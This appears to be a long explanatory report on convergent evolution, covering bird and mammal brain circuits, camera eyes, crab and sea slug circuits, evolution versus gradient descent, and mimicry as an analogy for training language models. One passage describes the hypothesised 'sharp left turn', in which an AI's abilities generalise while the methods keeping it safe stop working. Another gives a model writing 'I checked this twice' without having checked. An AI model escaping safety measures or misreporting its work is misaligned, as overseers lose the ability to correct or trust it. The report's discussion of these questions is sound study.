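In mice, other cortical neurons form before the input neurons of layer 4, and the integrating neurons of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick's DVR, the input neurons form first, and at the level of the entopallium the last neurons to form don't join the circuit. Most neurons in the hyperpallium, by contrast, form in the middle and late stages. Neurons from both stages settle in all three stations, so a neuron's time of birth does not indicate its later role.

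Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also labelled neurons in geckos. Input neurons formed first in the gecko's DVR, as in chicks, while output neurons formed first in its dorsal cortex, as in mice. The gecko's dorsal cortex grows from the same sector as the neocortex. The finding is based on eight embryos, with no statistical tests. If it holds, the order seen in mice may be an old one that geckos kept and birds lost, at least for circuits from the dorsal sector. That would fit partial inheritance better than fully separate origins.

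The circuits also develop differently. A single stem cell in the mouse can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the cortical circuit, whereas the excitatory neurons in the chick's DVR circuit come from at least two kinds of stem cell in different places.

This is strong evidence against homology only if homologous circuits must develop in the same way. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues defend that assumption by pointing to the cerebellum, whose circuitry is homologous across these animals and forms in the same order in all of them. They also note that nobody has described a three-station circuit in amphibians, and that later work failed to confirm an early report of one in fish. Still, they acknowledge that their methods cannot rule out homology. An ancestral circuit could have persisted while its development changed.

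Their mathematical model adds less. They simulated random networks that grew in the order observed in each species, and the real orders generally scored higher than shuffled ones on a measure called spectral energy. They suggest that similar functional demands shaped both circuits. But spectral energy describes the structure of a simulated network, and the simulation did not test how well either circuit processes sights or sounds.

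### Which cells match

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues used it on early-born neurons from chicks and mice, then used software to group the neurons by similarity in gene activity. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, formed groups that mixed the two species. Excitatory neurons, which form the three stations, mostly did not, and in four of their six groups more than 85% of the cells came from one species.

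In the second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) built an atlas of the chicken pallium and compared it with data from mice and reptiles. Their 2024 preprint covers 91,829 cells from adult birds and 142,429 from eight embryonic stages. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory types had a clear counterpart in the mouse, though some were in different locations. For example, one type found in a small part of the mouse amygdala is spread across the whole chicken pallium. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus also matched well.

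Elsewhere, the excitatory neurons matched poorly or matched cells other than their functional counterparts. The DVR's input neurons function like those in layer 4 but most resembled cells in the mouse's piriform cortex. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that these DVR neurons may descend from neurons that processed smells. The mesopallium integrates information, as layers 2 and 3 do, but its cells resembled those of the deep cortical layers and the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. Bastienne Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that you can build the same circuits from different cell types.

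The atlas also contains a case of convergence within a single brain. Neurons of the nidopallium (part of the DVR) and of the hyperpallium come from separate embryonic lineages and are still mostly distinct shortly before hatching. In adults, several cell types from the two regions are almost indistinguishable. Earlier tracing studies had found no sign that cells migrate between the regions. Zaremba and colleagues also compared which stretches of DNA were accessible for use, and found no significant differences between matching cell types from the two regions. They propose that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes the convergence.

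This weakens every argument that infers shared ancestry from gene activity. If two regions of one brain can come to use the same genes because they do similar work, so can a bird neuron and a mammal neuron. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* reported this objection in 2013, when researchers were debating the same resemblance using cruder data.

The third study examined enhancers, which are stretches of DNA where proteins bind to switch a gene on. Each cell type depends on particular combinations of binding sites. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained separate neural networks on human, mouse and chicken data to recognise a cell's type from its accessible DNA. They then gave the mammal-trained networks chicken DNA. The networks recognised the chicken's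 non-neuronal cells and the main classes of inhibitory neuron, but chicken excitatory neurons usually resembled several mammalian types at once.

The strongest links were between the bird mesopallium and the mammal's deep cortical layers, and between a cell type found in the bird nidopallium and hyperpallium and the mammal's upper cortical layers and piriform cortex. Hecker and colleagues tested the second link by putting a chicken enhancer, paired with a gene for a fluorescent protein, into mouse brains. The mouse cells that fluoresced were in the upper layers and the piriform cortex, as the networks had predicted. Mouse cells can therefore use a chicken's regulatory DNA, which is evidence that birds and mammals inherited some of the same machinery, even where their circuits may have separate origins.

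### What the studies leave open

All three studies found that inhibitory neurons changed little and excitatory neurons changed a lot, and all three linked the mesopallium to deep cortical neurons. The studies are not fully independent, because Fernando García-Moreno led the study by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues and jointly supervised the atlas.

The studies interpret the excitatory neurons differently. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues argue that the circuits evolved separately. Zaremba and colleagues regard the nidopallium as homologous to the mammalian amygdala and smell-related cortex, and only the input neurons of the hyperpallium as homologous to neurons in layers 4 and 5 of the neocortex. Hecker and colleagues find that their results fit neither Karten's scheme nor Puelles's. They suggest that the common ancestor already had cells with enhancers like those of neocortical neurons, and that each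 lineage then modified or repurposed them.

The studies also disagree about intermediate progenitors, cells that divide again before becoming neurons and so increase the number of neurons in the mammalian cortex. Zaremba and colleagues found clear counterparts in chicks and concluded that the common ancestor had intermediate progenitors. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, looking at an earlier stage, found no clear match. In *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) looked for these cells in turtles using the usual marker gene and detected none. This makes it less certain that the common ancestor had them, although one missing marker is weak evidence that the cells are absent.

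Experts drew different conclusions from the 2025 papers. Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's view. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) still describes the competing models of forebrain evolution as unresolved. *The proto-cortical amygdala* (2026) adds that the reptilian DVR and part of the mammalian amygdala both receive sensory signals from the thalamus, which suggests the connection from the thalamus to this part of the pallium could itself be inherited.

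The evidence suggests that the DVR and neocortical circuits evolved separately, mostly from inherited parts. The case for separate origins is weaker for the hyperpallium.

### Eyes and deep homology

The same mixture is clearer in the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses and squids. Both groups have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a retina. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had light-sensitive cells but no camera eye.

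The retinas of vertebrates and octopuses face opposite ways. In a vertebrate, light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the receptors. The nerve fibres run along the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's receptors face the incoming light and their fibres leave from behind, so it has no blind spot. The layouts reflect how the eyes form. The vertebrate retina grows out of the embryonic brain, while the cephalopod retina develops from a fold of the embryo's surface.

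Yet both eyes detect light with opsins, proteins from one ancient family, and both need the gene *Pax6* to develop. In the 1990s, researchers in Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse version of *Pax6* in parts of fly larvae that would normally become legs, wings or antennae. Extra eyes grew there, but they were a fly's compound eyes. A squid version of the gene later had the same effect. *Pax6* can therefore start eye development without determining the kind of eye that forms.

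Neil Shubin, Clifford Tabin and Sean Carroll introduced the term deep homology for such cases, in which separate lineages build organs with genes inherited from a common ancestor. The ancestor may have used *Pax6* to make a simple light-sensing organ, or more generally to form the head, with each lineage later recruiting it for eyes. In either case, the shared gene does not show that a camera eye requires *Pax6*.

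Someone who knew only optics and an animal's need for sharp images could predict a lens and a sheet of receptors, but would need to know the animal's ancestry to predict *Pax6* and how its embryo develops to predict which way the retina faces. Many apparent cases of convergence also combine inherited parts with parts that evolved separately, so it helps to ask which is true of each shared part. Birds and mammals almost certainly inherited the inhibitory neurons in their forebrains from a common ancestor, so the similarity of these neurons adds almost nothing to the evidence that the task requires them. The arrangement of the three stations may well have evolved twice, but both times in a vertebrate that already had a thalamus, a pallium and a supply of inhibitory cells.

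Octopuses are a better test because their ancestors had neither a thalamus nor a pallium. They solve puzzles and unscrew jars, but according to Quanta Magazine, their cognitive structures resemble ours only in being made of neurons. The match between birds and mammals is therefore a reason to expect a similar circuit in another vertebrate, but a much weaker reason to expect one in an animal or machine that started from different parts.

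## Circuits that behave alike until they are disturbed

Birds and mammals inherited many of the same neural parts from a common ancestor, but having the same parts does not guarantee the same mechanism. Even within one species, animals with the same neurons and nearly identical behaviour can differ severalfold in the strength of their neurons' connections. These differences have little visible effect until something disturbs the circuit. The best evidence comes from crabs, lobsters and sea slugs, because some of their circuits are so small that researchers can recognise the same neurons in every animal.

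### The pyloric rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach of a crab or lobster. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles involved in digestion and, according to *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, runs throughout the animal's life.

Each cycle has three phases. A pacemaker group, which includes the PD neurons, fires a burst of impulses that inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP rebounds and fires a burst, and then PY does the same. In lobsters, a cycle takes about 1.5 seconds on average.

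Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested how precisely a circuit must be tuned to produce this rhythm. Their model had three cells (one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY) and seven inhibitory synapses. The strength of a synapse could be anything from zero, meaning no connection, to 100 nanosiemens, enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. The three synapses onto PY had six possible strengths and the other four had five. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different mixtures of ion channels. Prinz and colleagues simulated every combination:

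5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of these fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the full set) fell within the lobsters' range on all 15 measures. These included every combination of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. To look for closer matches, Prinz and colleagues chose one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and found 534, 633 and 207 circuits, respectively, that matched them to within 10% on every measure. Most synapses in these groups still varied over the full range.

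The rhythm did constrain part of the mechanism. Almost 98% of the combinations failed, although the successful circuits were very diverse. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. The pacemaker acts on LP and PY through both fast and slow synapses. In successful circuits, the fast synapse onto LP and the slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong, which lets LP recover first. Real circuits have the same pattern. Someone who knew only the rhythm could therefore have predicted these features, but not the strengths of most individual synapses.

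The simulation covered only a coarse grid of synapse strengths and 16 model neurons. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to search the properties of the cells and synapses together. The method trains a neural network on simulations to estimate which settings could have produced a given recording.

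Real circuits vary as well. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold differences in many of the properties that matter for the crustacean circuit's activity. The rhythm itself is more uniform. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings from 346 wild-caught crabs under normal laboratory conditions. For measures such as cycle length and burst timing, the standard deviation was about a tenth of the average. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of crabs lie between 80% and 120% of the average, a 1.5-fold range.

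### Heat and the different ways to fail

Crabs live in water whose temperature varies widely. As a crab gets warmer, its pyloric rhythm speeds up, but each type of neuron continues to fire at the same point in the cycle (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015, *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*). *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences* puts the normal range at about 7 to 27°C. In more extreme heat the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", and different animals' circuits crash in different ways (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020, *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*).

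Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues catalogued how circuits behave when they fail. They divided recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 20-second segments. During some segments, researchers changed the temperature or acidity, or cut off signals from the rest of the nervous system. The rhythm was regular in 57% of the segments. In some of the others, the LP neuron fell silent or skipped cycles while the PD neuron kept its rhythm, or both neurons fired irregularly.

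Marder attributes the different crashes to the hidden differences between circuits. This is plausible but partly an inference. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* says only that researchers think variation in the neurons' electrical properties causes the variation in responses. An animal's recent surroundings may also contribute to the differences, since Marder and colleagues discuss data suggesting that the environment can change the temperature at which a circuit crashes.

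Computer models allow a more direct test because researchers know every setting. Onasch and Gjorgjieva simulated 7,690 circuits, each with two neurons that took turns firing, and altered the neurons' ion channels. They could predict a circuit's response to a particular change from a few of its conductances alone (measures of how easily current flows through its channels or synapses).

Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, examined which changes the pyloric rhythm tolerates. They produced 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but widely different conductances. Each model had 27 conductances for the cells' own ion channels and 7 for the synapses. They randomly changed all the conductances in one of these two sets, up to a chosen percentage, and checked whether the rhythm survived, repeating this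 1,000 times for each size of change. The models differed in how much disturbance they tolerated, but all 100 were more robust to changes in the synaptic conductances than in the cells' own.

The difference also appeared when only two values changed at a time, so it probably isn't just a result of changing 27 values in one case and 7 in the other. In one model, the rhythm survived in 49–58% of the tested area for pairs of cell conductances and in 62–94% for pairs of synapses. Fournier and colleagues caution that all the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, and that strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less effect the stronger it already is. Circuits that rely mainly on excitation might be more sensitive to changes in their synapses.

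### A cut in the brain of a sea slug

Researchers identified a synapse in the sea slug *Tritonia* that helps determine which animals a disturbance will impair. *Tritonia* escapes predatory sea stars by bending its whole body up and down for about a minute. Three types of neuron generate this rhythm, and two of them, C2 and VSI, send fibres through a nerve that connects the two sides of the brain.

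Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, cut this nerve in 11 animals and performed a sham operation on another 11. Before surgery, the two groups made similar numbers of bends per swim. The standard deviation of that number rose from 21% of the average to 64% after the cut, but stayed roughly constant after the sham operation. One animal with a cut nerve could no longer swim, while another still made five bends, one fewer than the sham-operated animal paired with it.

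C2 must excite VSI for the rhythm to continue. In an intact brain, C2 mostly triggers VSI's impulses at the far end of VSI's fibre, on the other side of the connecting nerve. C2 also both excites and inhibits the near part of VSI, but the strength of this inhibition doesn't affect swimming while the far connection works. Cutting the connecting nerve leaves only the near connection, and if its inhibition is strong, C2 can no longer excite VSI enough to keep the rhythm going.

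Among 26 isolated brains, the strength of this inhibition accounted for 44% of the variation in impairment. Sakurai and colleagues then altered the inhibition with a dynamic clamp, a device that measures a neuron's voltage and injects the current that a chosen synapse would produce. Strengthening or weakening the inhibition changed how badly the cut impaired the rhythm but did not affect the rhythm in intact brains. The inhibition is therefore a cause of the impairment.

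The difference between two animals may not be permanent. *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* (Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues, 2022) describes another apparent difference between individuals in *Tritonia*. Serotonin strengthened VSI's synapses in some animals and weakened them in others. Almost six years later, researchers found that the effect depended on how recently VSI had been active. The inhibition that predicts impairment could also vary over time within each animal. Whether or not it does, an observer could not have detected the difference in inhibition by watching the animals swim.

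### Rewiring one species to resemble another

Two other sea slugs, *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris*, swim by bending from side to side. According to Sakurai's account of the *Melibe and Dendronotus Dynamic Clamp paper* (2017), the two species probably inherited this behaviour, because every family in their group has members that swim this way. Their case shows that a mechanism can change while the behaviour it produces stays much the same, but it is not an example of convergence.

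The species also share recognisable neurons, including one called Si3. In *Melibe*, Si3 inhibits another neuron and fine-tunes a rhythm that other cells generate, whereas in *Dendronotus* it excites other neurons and drives the rhythm. Sakurai and Paul Katz blocked Si3's synapses with the drug curare, which slowed the rhythm in *Melibe* but stopped it in *Dendronotus*. When they used a dynamic clamp to replace the blocked synapses with artificial ones, the normal rhythm returned immediately.

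The researchers then used artificial synapses to give the *Dendronotus* neurons the connections found in *Melibe*. The neurons began to fire in bursts, as *Melibe* neurons do under curare. Medical Xpress (2017) describes this as the rhythmic, alternating activity that would underlie swimming. Neurons from one species can therefore work with the other's connections. These two species differ in what a connection does, whereas the crab models differed mainly in the strengths of a fixed set of connections.

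Finding the same neuron in two species is also weak evidence that it does the same job in both. *Command neuron for a half-center oscillator* (Sakurai, 2019) describes a neuron that helps generate the swimming rhythm in one species but is a command neuron upstream of the rhythm generator in another. *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues* (Lillvis, Gunaratne and Katz, 2012) reports finding *Tritonia*'s C2 neuron in three species that cannot swim as *Tritonia* does.

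### Why selection leaves these differences in place

All these cases involve degeneracy, in which different structures produce the same output. Selection can favour one mechanism over another only if they affect survival or reproduction differently under the conditions the animals meet. Tamvacakis and colleagues note that cuts like the one in *Tritonia* are unlikely to occur in nature. Selection has therefore had little opportunity to act on differences that matter only after such a cut.

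Consider two animals with different rules for when to breed. One breeds when the days are long, and the other when the weather is warm. Where their ancestors lived, long days were always warm and short days were always cold, so both rules gave the same answer every year. The rules disagree in a warm winter. Two more rules, which require both cues or either cue, also fit everything the ancestors met:

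| Conditions | Long days | Warm weather | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cold (familiar) | no | no | no | no |
| Long and warm (familiar) | breed | breed | breed | breed |
| Short and warm (new) | no | breed | no | breed |
| Long and cold (new) | breed | no | no | breed |

If there are n possible situations and selection has tested a yes-or-no rule in k of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ rules fit the tested situations. Five yes-or-no cues make 32 situations, and even if the ancestors met 20 of these, 4,096 (2¹²) rules would fit. These rules would not be equally likely to evolve, since a rule that uses one cue may need fewer parts than a rule that uses five, but they would all produce the same responses in the situations the ancestors met.

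Fewer circuits can work when they have to cope with a wider range of conditions. Crabs regularly experience changes in temperature, which may explain why their circuits perform so similarly across the normal range but differ so much beyond it. Prinz and colleagues note that real circuits also have to work when various chemicals alter the activity of their neurons, and that adding this requirement could eliminate many of the 452,516 successful models. Even so, if each new requirement ruled out nine in ten of the remaining models, about 45 would be left after four requirements.

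### Disturbance as a test of shared mechanism

A single disturbance can miss a real difference. In the table, a warm winter distinguishes "long days" from "warm weather", but not from "both". The same thing happens in crabs, where two different circuit mechanisms can produce similar versions of another stomach rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm. Powell et al. found that input from a sensory neuron affected both versions alike, though it acted through different synapses. A hormone that activated the same current in the same neuron in both versions affected them differently.

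The value of a test for a shared mechanism depends on how often circuits with different mechanisms would pass it. Suppose that circuits with the same mechanism respond alike to a disturbance 90% of the time, and circuits with different mechanisms do so 50% of the time. A matching response favours a shared mechanism by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while a mismatch favours different mechanisms by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Matches under five independent disturbances would raise the factor for a shared mechanism to 1.8⁵, or about 19. Under normal conditions, nearly all working circuits behave alike whatever their mechanism, so a match gives a factor close to 1.

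Testing two systems in new situations can show that they follow different rules. But two systems can also follow the same rule in every situation and compute it differently, and to detect that, researchers have to disturb the parts themselves, as they did with curare and the dynamic clamp. Both approaches apply to artificial networks. There, new situations include images altered to fool a network and, when a network's motives seem human-like, strong optimization towards a goal.

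Whether two circuits match also depends on the level of description. Two crabs whose rhythms break down differently may have the same neurons and wiring but different connection strengths. A biologist could safely infer from one crab which neuron sets the pace in the other, but not which of the two would stop digesting first in a heatwave.

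## What kind of biological process training on human text resembles

Natural selection produced the owl's delay lines and the crab's pyloric rhythm, whereas gradient descent produces language models. A pattern found in animals carries over to models only if its cause is also present in training.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Both processes accumulate small changes that improve performance, without anyone having to design the result. They differ in several ways that could affect which mechanisms they produce.

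| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Mutations arise at random with respect to what would help | A calculation finds the direction that reduces the error |
| What changes | The frequencies of variants in a population | The weights of one network |
| What the process produces | A genome, which builds an animal that then learns | The weights that do the work |
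| What becomes of learning | Most of it disappears when the animal dies | It stays in the weights |

The randomness of mutation matters less than it might seem. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple evolutionary procedure for a single network. Each step adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. If the error L falls, the change stays. If the error rises by ΔL, the change stays with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is. They proved that for very small mutations, the average change in a weight w per step is

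−(βσ²/2) × ∂L/∂w

This is the rule for gradient descent, with βσ²/2 as the step size. The procedure does not need a population. But the result describes the average of many runs, and any single run also contains random noise. The proof also does not cover more complicated schemes, such as those where members of a population exchange information or the network's layout mutates. It probably does not cover biological evolution either, because that involves sexual reproduction and changes in body plan.

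In large networks the noise can dominate. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to adjust all the weights of billion-weight language models with an evolutionary method. The method, evolution strategies, adds different random noise to the weights of several copies of a model, scores each copy on a task, and moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared it with GRPO, a standard post-training method that uses gradients. When they trained on each of four tasks separately for 300 rounds, evolution strategies scored slightly higher on all four, for example 78.6% against 74.5% on arithmetic puzzles. When they trained one model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 rounds for each, evolution strategies moved the weights roughly 100 times as far as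 GRPO.

Nearly all of that extra movement was drift. Hoy and colleagues show that weights with little effect on the task wander at random, over a total distance of about

√(α²dT/N)

where α is the step size (0.00075), d the number of weights (about 4 billion), T the number of rounds and N the number of noisy copies (30). The formula fits their measurements closely:

| Rounds | Distance from the formula | Measured distance |
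|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 87 |
| 200 | 122 | 123 |
| 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 400 | 173 | 173 |

This resembles genetic drift, but it did some harm. After all four tasks, the general knowledge test score of the model trained with evolution strategies had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while that of the model trained with GRPO had risen to 78.3%. Evolution strategies did better on an instruction-following test. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a larger loss in a smaller model. Its accuracy on an older task fell by about 10% as training continued, even after its score on the new task had levelled off.

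So two search methods can reach similar scores but produce models whose differences show up only on other tasks, much as cutting the nerve exposed differences between sea slugs. But both searches started from the same pretrained model, so this is a case of parallel evolution. Hoy and colleagues also found that models with weights partway between the two solutions still performed well, so the solutions may be variations on one mechanism. We can't tell from the experiment whether the two methods would produce the same circuits from random weights.

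The difference in the third row of the first table is probably the most important. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, too few to set the strength of each of the brain's trillions of connections, so it can only specify how to grow a brain that learns. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026), a blog post about analogies between evolution and AI, similarly argues that a training run produces an actual AI, while evolution does not produce individual brains. Many of the constraints on evolving a brain come from having to grow it. For example, a mutation that improves one organ can harm another that uses the same gene. A single weight can also affect many outputs, but gradient descent adjusts the other weights in the same step and can often compensate for any harm.

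### Convergence as evidence about pressures

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argued in 2023 that convergent evolution can still tell us about AI. They imagine alien scientists who have models of Earth's animals and some evolutionary history, but know nothing about our physics. From the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, the aliens could learn something about how water resists a moving body. Kulveit and Hadshar think we are in a similar position with intelligence, since we can see many systems that have it but don't know the laws behind it. If very different lineages repeatedly evolve the same way of processing information, the pressure responsible may also act on AI.

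Kulveit and Hadshar add that every convergence depends on some condition. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies, but both are vertebrates, and an invertebrate in the same water does not develop that body. (Squid are streamlined too, but they swim by jet propulsion.) They describe a basin, the range of starting points from which selection leads to the same result. Using a convergence as evidence about AI requires showing that AI systems are inside the basin, and Kulveit and Hadshar admit that its edges are often hard to find.

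The earlier cases differ greatly in this respect. Any device that detects the direction of motion from two points must treat their signals differently and include a nonlinear step, whether it is made of neurons or code, so that basin includes artificial networks. The three-station circuit of birds and mammals is known only from animals that already had a thalamus and a pallium, so its basin could be much smaller.

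### Pope's objection and the replies

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to citing human evolution as a precedent for a "sharp left turn" in AI. In a sharp left turn, an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Some people who worry about AI expect this to happen, and they cite humans because our abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

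Pope's explanation is specific to evolution. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion of them in 20 years. Most animals lose nearly all of this learning when they die, and evolution then makes one small adjustment to the genome. Pope roughly estimates that once human culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than evolution could supply it. AI training doesn't discard learning this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump. If culture made the human jump nearly certain whether or not learning systems in general tend to make such jumps, the human case is almost no evidence for or against that tendency.

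Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued their genetic fitness, we would surely find that reassuring about AI. He concluded that what did happen must therefore count as evidence too. Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible. Both can be right, because if the reassuring outcome was very unlikely from the start, failing to observe it should change our beliefs only slightly.

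Another reply disputes the history. Animals also pass on information without genes, for example by teaching and imitation, and nobody understands well enough why human culture took off to be sure that the cause was peculiar to evolution. This seems a fair criticism of Pope's confidence, but not of the rule behind the objection. In the exchange with Mowshowitz, Pope explains that two processes must share causes that play the same role in both, and that superficial similarity is irrelevant. This rule is compatible with Kulveit and Hadshar's argument, since finding out whether AI is inside a basin amounts to checking for shared causes.

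### Selective breeding and learning within a lifetime

Some writers prefer to compare training to selective breeding. A breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and which traits to breed for. Developers likewise choose the text, the practice tasks and the rewards. On this view, dogs are a better guide than wild animals to what deliberate selection can achieve.

The comparison with breeding captures the developers' control, but not how changes arise. A breeder must wait for useful variation and then accept or reject whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each batch of examples. Breeding for a behavior also doesn't determine which mechanism produces it. Someone who keeps the calmest puppies in each litter may be selecting for less fear, more attachment to people or sluggishness, and all three look the same in a quiet kennel.

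Pope and a commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* think a person's learning within a lifetime is a closer match. Brains and language models both learn by adjusting connections, partly from prediction and partly from reward, and both take in a lot of language. But a child also learns through a body and from other people's reactions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

These comparisons are most useful for suggesting what to look for in language models, and none of them can replace studying the models themselves. *The evolution argument sucks* compares the problem to estimating casualties in a particular war. The average of all past wars is a reasonable place to start, but almost any direct evidence about the war in question is more informative.

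### Three readings of training on human text

If a language model and a person turn out to have similar internal structure, there are at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The explanations are a way of reasoning about training, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

| Reading | Why the internals would match | Where they should match |
|---|---|---|
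| Shared pressure | The model and the person face the same problem | Where the problem allows few solutions, even in networks that never saw human data |
| Inheritance | Human text contains structure that human minds produced | In arbitrary human conventions too, but only in networks trained on human data |
| Mimicry | Training favours reproducing the outward signs of human thought | In whatever is needed to produce the signs, and not necessarily behind them |

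Arithmetic illustrates all three. Any system that adds long numbers reliably has to handle carrying, which is a shared pressure. Base ten is a human convention, so a model that uses it internally probably inherited it from text. And a model that writes "I checked this twice" may be reproducing what people write after checking, without having checked anything.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that few kinds of mind work well, so systems under pressure to be competent will resemble each other whatever their hardware, and that training data matters more than the use of transistors or gradient descent. Viteri also concedes that models fresh from pretraining are "pretty alien". One reason may be that their task differs somewhat from ours. A person writes to persuade someone or to remember something, while a model in pretraining has to predict what thousands of different writers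 will write next. No human does that, although predicting a description of the world often requires keeping track of the same facts as its author.

Inheritance through text is less direct than inheritance through genes. A genome contains the instructions themselves, but most text contains only the results of thinking, so a model has to reconstruct some process that would produce them. Textbooks and worked examples are a partial exception because they describe procedures step by step. If a model and humans share a mechanism, the model may have inherited it through text, so, as with birds and mammals, the match is weak evidence that the problem requires that mechanism.

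Mimicry describes pretraining most directly, because the training objective compares the model's predictions only with human text. However, the biological term suggests deception, which pretraining does not reward. Post-training can add other pressures. When developers reward a model for code that passes tests, the code has to work, whether or not it looks like a person wrote it.

### Flies without stings

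Many hoverflies have the black and yellow colours of wasps but no sting. This is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species gains protection by resembling a dangerous or distasteful one. Predators impose the selection, and they can select only for features they notice.

Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, measured how closely a mimic has to resemble its model. They scanned flies and wasps, blended the scans, and printed insects such as one that was half fly and half wasp. Wild great tits learned that dishes marked with a fly held a mealworm and dishes marked with a wasp did not. After about ten days with the blends, the birds could tell even blends that were 75% wasp from pure wasps.

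Other predators were easier to fool. Mantises treated a half-wasp much like a full wasp, and crab spiders seemed to do the same, but jumping spiders did so only when the print was 75% wasp. Young chickens paid most attention to colour and then to size; pattern and shape mattered less. A fly doesn't need a sting as long as its predators judge it by sight, but how closely it must resemble a wasp depends on which predators hunt it. A fly hunted mainly by mantises can remain a poor copy, while one hunted by birds is under pressure to become a better one.

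In pretraining, the error measure takes the predator's place, and it is much stricter than a mantis. For text of a given kind, a model's average error is

average error = H + D

where H is the part that nobody could predict and D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. D reaches zero only when the model gives every possible continuation the right probability in every context. Even then, the probabilities could come from more than one process. Rare contexts also count for very little. If a model has an extra error of 2 on one word in a million, its average rises by only 0.000002, so it can be badly wrong there at almost no cost.

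### Butterflies that use the same genes

*Heliconius* butterflies that mimic each other also share a mechanism for producing their wing patterns. These butterflies all taste bad, and species that live together often have the same pattern, so predators need to learn only one warning (Müllerian mimicry). *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* separated about 10 million years ago, and their matching patterns mostly come from separate mutations in the DNA that regulates the same three genes.

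*Genetic parallelism underpins convergent mimicry coloration in Lepidoptera* (Ben Chehida, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing over much longer periods. In four species from another group of butterflies, variants linked to a yellow band on the forewing lie in the same part of the gene *ivory*. Disabling *ivory* in one of these species turned its black and orange scales yellow. A reversed stretch of DNA that contains *ivory* is also linked to the difference between two mimetic patterns in a moth whose lineage separated from the butterflies' about 120 million years ago.

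The genes probably match because moths and butterflies inherited the same system for colouring their wings, in which a few genes can change the pattern without doing much harm elsewhere. This is close to deep homology. Predators can't see which genes a butterfly uses, so they did not select for the match. *A Conserved Supergene Locus Controls Colour Pattern Diversity in Heliconius Butterflies* points out that if the same genes also produce patterns that differ between species, they may be important in wing evolution generally and not just in convergence. Two of these genes, *ivory* and *optix*, do control wing colours across butterflies and moths.

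Some of the matches are also inherited more directly, because close relatives within *Heliconius* have often acquired the same variants by interbreeding. *Deep Convergence, Shared Ancestry, and Evolutionary Novelty* reports that four of seven stretches of regulatory DNA in *Heliconius melpomene* show some homology with those behind similar patterns in *Heliconius erato*.

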